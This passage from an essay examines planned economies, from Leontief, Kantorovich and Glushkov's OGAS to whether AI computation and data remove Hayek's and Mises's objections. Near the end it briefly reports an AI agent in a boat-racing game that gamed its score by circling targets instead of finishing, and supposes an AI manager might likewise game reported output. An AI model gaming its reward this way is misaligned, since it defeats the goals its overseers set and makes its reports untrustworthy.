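Wassily Leontief had developed a method, input-output analysis, for calculating how much of each good an economy must produce to meet final demand. Samothrakis (2020) explains it in *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning*. Let x be the list of outputs, d the list of final demands, and A a table of how much of each good is needed to make one unit of every good. Then x = Ax + d, and solving for x accounts for every round of inputs at once, including the inputs needed to make other inputs. But Samothrakis cites evidence that Soviet officials considered it "bourgeois" to start from final demand. They started from industrial goods such as steel instead.

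Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, call material balances, the method planners used most, "demonstrably inefficient". A plan is balanced if the uses of each good don't exceed its sources. Many plans may pass this test, including some that send steel to the wrong places, and the balances give planners no way to choose among them.

### Kantorovich and shadow prices

In the late 1930s, engineers from a Leningrad plywood trust asked the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to divide different kinds of wood among their machines to make the most plywood in the right proportions. Each machine was faster with some kinds of wood than with others. Kantorovich saw that many planning problems had the same form, and in 1939 he published a general method for solving them. Economists now call it linear programming, which finds the best value of a total when the total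 and the limits on it are all simple sums. He shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics for this work, and Feng apparently alluded to the prize in his lecture.

Suppose a factory has 100 machine-hours and 70 logs. A plain panel takes one hour and one log, and the planners value it at 3 points. A fine panel takes two hours and one log, and they value it at 4. The best plan is 40 plain panels and 30 fine ones, which uses all the hours and logs and is worth 240 points.

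If the factory had one more machine-hour, the best plan would be 39 plain panels and 31 fine ones, worth 241 points, so the extra hour is worth 1 point. With the hours back at 100 and one more log, the best plan would be 42 plain panels and 29 fine ones, worth 242 points, so the extra log is worth 2. These values are called shadow prices. Each is the amount that one more unit of a scarce resource would add to the plan's total value. The same calculation produces both the plan and the shadow prices, without anyone buying or selling anything.

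A manager can use the multipliers much like market prices. Suppose an engineer suggests a new panel that is worth 6 points and takes one hour and three logs. Used elsewhere, the hour is worth 1 point and the logs are worth 6, for a total of 7, so the factory should not make the panel. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, describes Kantorovich's multipliers as playing the role of accounting prices. They are a good answer to Mises's claim that planners could have no common unit of cost. Hayek described such values in 1945, when he wrote that even a single mind with all the data would have to attach a numerical index to each scarce resource.

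However, someone had to supply the points, the hours and the number of logs in each panel. If the manager hides ten machine-hours and reports 90, the program recommends 50 plain panels and 20 fine ones, worth 230 points. The shadow prices are still 1 and 2, and planners cannot detect the lie from the printout.

Soviet planners made little use of the method for the economy as a whole. Valuing resources by their scarcity conflicted with the official doctrine that value comes from labour, and Kantorovich's wartime book on the subject was not published until 1959.

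### Glushkov's network

By then some Soviet scientists wanted to computerise planning entirely. In the early 1960s Viktor Glushkov, who ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began work on a national network later known by its Russian initials, OGAS. A main centre in Moscow would connect to up to 200 regional centres, which would connect to some 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Managers would send in data as events happened, and planners would continually revise the plan. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, but dropped the idea on the advice of the president of the Academy of Sciences.

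Glushkov estimated that the national computer network would cost 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and told the leadership that it would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes together. The Central Statistical Administration, which would have lost control of its data, objected early on. The proposal reached the Politburo in 1970. By Glushkov's later account, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued that computers could start with simpler jobs, such as controlling lights and music in henhouses to make the hens lay more, which he had seen them do. The leadership paid for computers in individual enterprises and ministries but not for the national network. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data.

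The Soviet Union never tried computerised planning, as Feng could fairly point out. It had the chance to begin, but its own institutions turned it down, partly because ministries didn't want others to see or control their information.

### Too little computing or bad incentives

The technological explanation has some force. In a fiercely partisan foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by Nikolai Fedorenko, a leading Soviet planning theorist, that even computers would need 30,000 years to work out one year's plan in full detail and make it balance. A computer ten million times as fast would need about 26 hours, and the speed of the fastest machines has since increased by more than that. If computing speed had been the only obstacle, Feng would be right about the past and probably about the future.

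Maltsev adds, though, that the figures used in the plan contradicted one another because officials at different levels had different interests. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting targets, and planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. If a manager with a target of 100 tractors made the 120 he was capable of, 120 would become his new target, and he would have no spare capacity to cover a broken machine or a late delivery. He was better off making 103 and telling the ministry that he was at his limit.

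Others exaggerated their output. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials in Uzbekistan reported huge quantities of cotton that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it. Even honest managers had a reason to waste resources. According to Maltsev, planned profit was a percentage of costs, so a factory that spent more was entitled to more profit.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified a further problem, the soft budget constraint. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has little reason to buy less when prices rise, and good reason to hoard materials in case of shortage. This would have wrecked Lange's procedure too. Suppose the metal buyers in the earlier example are state firms that order 200 tonnes at any price. At a price of 100, the shortage is 100 tonnes. The board can end it by doubling the price, which raises supply to 200 tonnes, but no buyer will economise,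 and the metal will go to idle stockpiles as readily as to urgent uses.

Two episodes suggest that incentives alone did great damage. In 1967 the authorities fixed the wage budget of a chemical works at Shchekino, south of Moscow, for several years and let the plant share out what it saved by employing fewer people. It shed about a thousand workers while output rose steeply. New equipment explains part of the rise, but the managers had evidently known that they employed too many people. Later, officials raised the targets and took back much of the savings, and the gains faded.

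Hungary went further in 1968 and abolished compulsory annual targets for its firms, so planners had much less to calculate. Shortages became milder but didn't go away, and Kornai found firms still bargaining with ministries for subsidies, tax relief and easy credit. Because the state still set many prices, the reform is an imperfect test of whether a lack of computing was the main problem. Still, if it had been, reducing the calculation so much should have helped more.

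Other evidence fits both explanations. The Soviet Union was much better at building rockets and power stations than at making shoes. Rockets were easier to plan because they involved fewer products and a single customer with clear wants. Military inspectors in the factories could also reject bad work, while shoppers could only look elsewhere for better shoes.

The two explanations also overlap. Better data could have exposed some of the lies, since a satellite photograph can show that a field is empty. But the more a plan depends on reported data, the more a manager gains by distorting his report. Ova distinguishes two obstacles to planning, computation and truthful input. He concludes that the first is weaker than its popularisers believe, while the second remains. The Soviet evidence supports him on truthful input, but it can't show how much modern computers would have helped, because no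 planned economy has ever had them.

Fernández Salguero complains that people often judge one system by its ideal theorem and the other by its historical failures. Feng does this when he compares future planning with present capitalism, and Maltsev does the reverse. A fair comparison would need a planned economy and a market economy that both had modern computers, and no such pair has existed. According to Samothrakis, Chile came closest to automated planning with Project Cybersyn, a system for monitoring state factories in the early 1970s. It was only partly working when Augusto Pinochet seized power in 1973, and the new regime dismantled it. China and Vietnam turned to markets before computing became cheap, and Cuba and North Korea have never had much computing power.

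## Whether AI removes the obstacles to planning

A planner without market prices needs enough computing power, the knowledge that goes into the calculation, and honest reports from people who may gain by lying. The planner must also account for products that nobody has invented yet. Better algorithms have removed most of the computing problem, and AI makes much local knowledge easier to collect. Honest reporting and invention remain hard, partly because much of AI's information about what people want comes from their choices in markets.

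### Computing the plan

Ova assumes that a realistic plan has at least ten billion variables, one for each combination of product, place, date and circumstance. Ten million products in a hundred regions on ten dates would give that many. He estimates that a computer doing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would take about six days to solve a linear plan of this size.

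The estimate relies on a 2019 algorithm whose number of steps grows roughly as N^2.37, where N is the number of variables. An older bound of N^3.5 would imply about three billion years on the same machine. Both figures are rough because they leave out constant factors, which can be enormous in the theoretically fastest methods. But they also ignore that most products need only a few inputs, which makes real plans much easier to solve.

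AI has since improved some of the underlying mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in about n^2.25 steps. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka 2026) explains the method and writes out the steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier 2026) describes a paper OpenAI released on 24 November, which gives a partly machine-checked proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 under the previous record and 8 with the method taught in school. Fast linear programming uses this kind of multiplication but also has other steps, so the time needed to compute a plan will not fall in exact proportion.

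On the same day in November, OpenAI released an efficient algorithm for linear programming in which the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The mathematician Stephen Smale had included finding such an algorithm in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. The result matters more to theorists than to a planning office, because existing software already handled long numbers well.

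Neither result addresses Ova's main caveat, that real plans are not linear. A planner can't build two-fifths of a steel mill, and a mill costs a great deal before it produces its first tonne. Choosing which of fifty possible projects to build means choosing among about a thousand trillion combinations. No known method always finds the best combination quickly as such problems grow, and most computer scientists think none exists. Planning for more contingencies also adds variables, and with ten times as many, even the linear plan would take over 200 times as long to compute at Ova's exponent.

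But Ova also points out that markets don't find the best combination either. They reach a workable approximation without anyone seeing the whole problem. A planner could settle for an approximation too, and software often finds very good ones. Limited computing power is therefore no longer a strong reason to think planning must fail, and Feng was right on this point.

### Moving knowledge to headquarters

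Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI also weakens Hayek's objection to planning, that the relevant facts are scattered among many people. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. A manager can put effort into learning what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. Her reward depends on how the three parties divide the income afterwards, which in turn depends on what she could earn without the others. She could earn more without them if she owned her café, so ownership gives her more reason to make the effort.

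The model divides the income by the Shapley value, which pays each party what it adds to the group, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters does, and she adds only what she could earn alone, because the two managers can't work together without headquarters. In a sixth, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third, she joins last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés.

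Who should own the cafés then depends on two numbers. The first, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could realise without headquarters. The second, λ, is the factor by which the value of her effort rises when headquarters can direct both cafés together.

Suppose an extra hour of learning local tastes adds $6 to what her café can earn with headquarters' help and $1.20 to what it can earn without, so α is 0.2. If she owns the café, she gets a sixth of the $6 and half of the $1.20, or $1.60, on top of the part that never changes. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has no fallback, but coordination multiplies the $6 by λ and she gets a sixth of the result, or λ dollars. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive if λ is more than 1.6, or in general if λ > 1 + 3α.

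This assumes headquarters can use the knowledge each café depends on. If only the manager on the spot can use it, headquarters gains nothing from owning the second café while its manager is absent, so the multiplier disappears and the hour earns her only $1 under central ownership.

| Local knowledge | Value of λ | Reward if headquarters owns both cafés | Reward if each manager owns her café |
|---|---|---|---|
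| Only the manager can use it | Any | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| Headquarters can use it | 1.5 | $1.50 | $1.60 |
| Headquarters can use it | 2 | $2.00 | $1.60 |

The top row is Hayek's case, in which local control is better no matter how valuable coordination would be. AI moves the firm to one of the lower rows by turning what the manager knows into data that headquarters can copy. Sales records can show which customers like peppermint ice cream, and a model can learn skilled workers' habits from recordings of their work. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership might be better overall even at a λ of 1.5, because it also gives headquarters more reason to invest.

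Headquarters must also be able to process all this information. If there are a hundred cafés, α is 0.2 and headquarters can process information from only fifty, the condition in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's extended model requires λ to exceed about 2.4. If AI lets headquarters process information from all hundred, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

Firms centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite to head office, where staff decided what each store would stock. US retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Computers were only one cause of that decline, but it fits the theory.

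Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local, because models do worse on rare cases with little data and the law may require a human pilot or judge. They expect these exceptions to shrink if AI matches people at all kinds of mental work.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could just as well move power outwards. A franchise often keeps the knowledge that is hardest to copy, such as marketing and supply-chain skills, at headquarters, while the local manager follows a manual. AI could give that knowledge to a café owner, who might then not need the chain. It could also let one person do work that used to take a department. AI may also spread too quickly for any headquarters to keep it to itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge can flow outwards, but think the gains from coordination will usually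 favour the centre. The model can't settle this, because it takes λ and α as given and nobody has measured them for a whole economy.

Goldfarb also has "quibbles with the leap" from a model of a firm to conclusions about Hayek and socialism. By the same logic, he says, the forces he describes would herald a new age of democratic capitalism. He leaves it to others to judge the leap, but there is good reason to doubt it. A café chain buys flour, rents premises and hires staff at market prices, and its customers can go elsewhere. Headquarters uses those prices to work out whether its central plan is making or wasting money. Without them, the dollar amounts in the example have no meaning. As Ova puts it, "Walmart's interior is a plan", and the prices outside constrain it. The model therefore supports the case for bigger firms, or for a state that directs a market, far better than the case for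 planning without market prices.

### Learning from choices that nobody makes any more

Xu, the economist who rejected AI planning in 2018, thought the idea contradicted itself. AI uses data on what people buy to learn what they want. If the state abolishes markets, people stop producing this data, and the old records soon stop reflecting what they want. Xu thought a planner could manage production and distribution from the existing data only if technology stood still and factories kept making the same things.

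Ova makes the same argument about prices and adds a reason why the planner can't just ask people what they want. If people give up nothing by asking for more, and bigger requests bring bigger deliveries, everyone exaggerates and the reports become useless. A planner can discourage this by giving each person a limited number of points to use on requests, but those points are a budget, and the number each good requires is its price.

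Rationing without points doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose the state fixes the price of a loaf 3 roubles below the level at which supply would meet demand, and people value an hour of their time at 6 roubles. In Ova's model, the queue grows until the wait is half an hour, so each buyer loses time worth the 3 roubles saved on the price. The planner can tell from the queue that bread is scarce, but only because people spend time waiting, which benefits nobody.

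Ova calls his claim about AI planners an argument and not a theorem. He says it would be refuted by a working method of discovering people's true preferences and costs without making them choose within a budget, but he knows of no such method. Faster computers would not refute the claim.

His argument works against a planner who abolishes every kind of price, but it rules out less than it may seem to. Since 2005 the American charity network now called Feeding America has let food banks bid for donated food with an artificial currency, so they reveal what they need most without anyone paying money. Lange's planners would also have kept consumer markets and continued to get data from them. Ova also cites a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, but it is as much a problem for markets as for planners. It shows that a buyer and a seller who each hide what a good is worth to them can't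 always reach an efficient deal without outside money.

Automation might remove some of the people who lie to planners. But Xu was too optimistic in expecting that, because machines have no interests of their own, a factory without workers would have no incentive problems. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent on a boat-racing game by rewarding its score, and the agent learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the race. A planner who rewards an AI manager for reported output could get a similar result. Still, engineers can inspect and retrain a machine more easily than a ministry could reform its managers.

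Some of the worst failures of planning had little to do with a lack of planning methods. Xu blames the famine of the Great Leap Forward partly on a political system in which bad news could not spread, and he expects people to hide their opinions from any state that ignores their privacy. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used it to seize grain while millions starved; better data would have made the seizures more efficient.

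### Products that do not exist yet

Xu's exception for an economy with fixed technology shows how much of his case depends on invention. People often don't know whether they want a new product until they see it, so a planner can't use past purchases to work out how much to make. Inventors also tend to have little money, but in a market they can go to venture capitalists, who risk their own and their clients' money on ideas that nobody can yet assess. Xu says a machine could never do this job, because good investors rely on intuition, which nobody can measure or teach.

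Several of his claims about what machines cannot learn are now out of date. He wrote that a sensor for smell was scientifically impossible, although electronic noses already existed. In 2023, Brian Lee and colleagues published a neural network in *Science* that described the smell of unfamiliar molecules about as well as a typical trained panellist. He also thought the most creative part of any field was intuition and that machines could not acquire it. The matrix multiplication proof is a clear counterexample, at least in mathematics.

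His point about goals has held up better. A firm can tell a machine to maximise profit, but the aim of a national economy is everyone's welfare, and people disagree about what that requires. A more capable machine might describe the disagreement more accurately, but someone would still have to decide whose wishes come first.

The most direct reply to Feng is Michael Timothy Bennett and Sean Welsh's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (Quillette, 2022). It borrows a distinction from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. The AI can exploit the option that has worked best so far, or explore others that may turn out better. Exploiting works well in a closed and familiar setting, but an economy keeps changing. Bennett and Welsh argue that many people trying contradictory things will find more improvements than one authority following one policy, and that competition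 corrects mistakes because customers can leave.

Their description of AI as a brittle mimic that needs ten thousand labelled pictures to tell cats from dogs no longer fits the leading models. Their argument about exploration doesn't depend on that description, since they apply the argument even to the most intelligent AI possible, which they say would do best to copy itself and let the copies specialise. But this is an argument for variety, which a state can also provide. The Soviet Union had rival aircraft design bureaus under Mikoyan, Sukhoi and Yakovlev, which built some excellent planes.

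The difficulty is deciding who may try an idea that the planner thinks is bad. In a market, an inventor turned down by ten investors can ask an eleventh. A single planning authority, even one that runs many experiments, would have to fund people who disagree with it and close down its own failures. Bennett and Welsh go too far when they say that every beneficial innovation came from an individual breaking ranks, since governments paid for much of the early internet. But AI doesn't solve the problem, because an inventor whose idea the planner rejects still needs permission and money to try it.

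### Designs for a new planned economy

Supporters of planning have tried to answer these objections by limiting what the plan does. Wang and Li (2017), in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition*, propose that the Chinese state own three internet platforms, one each for data, online shopping and finance. The platforms would not compete with one another, but public and private firms would compete as suppliers on them, as airlines compete at a state-owned airport where air traffic controllers allocate the take-off slots.

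Firms would make specialised goods to order. For mass-produced goods, the platforms would forecast demand from shopping, travel and payment records and publish monthly, quarterly and yearly production guides, which suppliers could use when making their own decisions. Wang and Li call the result a "plan-oriented market economy". They keep markets partly because they think no other system has been as innovative.

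This is the weaker version of Feng's claim worked out in some detail, and it avoids most of the objections from Ova and Xu because people still buy and sell. Its weakness is that the same state companies would forecast demand, set standards, police the suppliers, lend them money and decide which new products to promote, so a supplier that fell out with those companies would have no alternative.

Samothrakis goes further and plans in physical units, such as litres of milk and hours of labour, with no prices inside the plan. Each day citizens would report what they need, factories would report how much of each input they use at different levels of output, and a computer would revise the plan overnight. He judges a plan by its worst shortfall, so plenty of bread can't make up for a lack of milk. In his simulations, ordinary computers easily planned for 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final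 ones.

He would plan only for necessities, where he thinks people's wants are similar and change slowly, and he accepts that markets may do better where tastes differ widely. Necessities are a sensible place to try planning, because the knowledge problem is smallest there. But his model assumes that everyone finds it in their interest to cooperate, which was not true of Soviet managers.

Fernández Salguero compared a planner and a market in the same computer simulation, with 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. He scored each by a "loss" that combines eleven harms, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and corruption. The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. A version of the market with better protection against shocks scored 0.27. The planner did better than the market in all ten main scenarios and all five further ones, and still did better when a program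 searched for conditions that would make it do worse.

The result looks decisive, but Fernández Salguero himself explains why it doesn't show that planning is better:

- The program assigns the 140 firms to industries at random, so in a typical run 61 of the 150 industries have no firm at all, and no new firm can enter them. The planner supplies every industry.
- The planner knows which inputs each industry needs and how much it can produce, while the firms never have to buy inputs from one another.
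- The planner follows a rule that puts essential goods first, and the market has no rationing or reserves that do the same.
- The program fixes the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever the planner does.

The planner's estimates of demand are off by only about 3% on average, and the errors are random. Nobody in the main simulation hides spare capacity or asks for more than they need.

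In a separate test, people do lie by exaggerating their needs, and the program penalizes them when their reports differ too much from an independent estimate. It catches 91% of the lies, and liars end up worse off on average. Fernández Salguero cautions that the test covers only this kind of exaggeration and treats the independent estimate as a stand-in for the truth. AI could make such estimates easier to produce, for example by counting lorries at a factory gate. But the planner would have nothing against which to check a manager's private guess about what his factory could achieve with a different machine.
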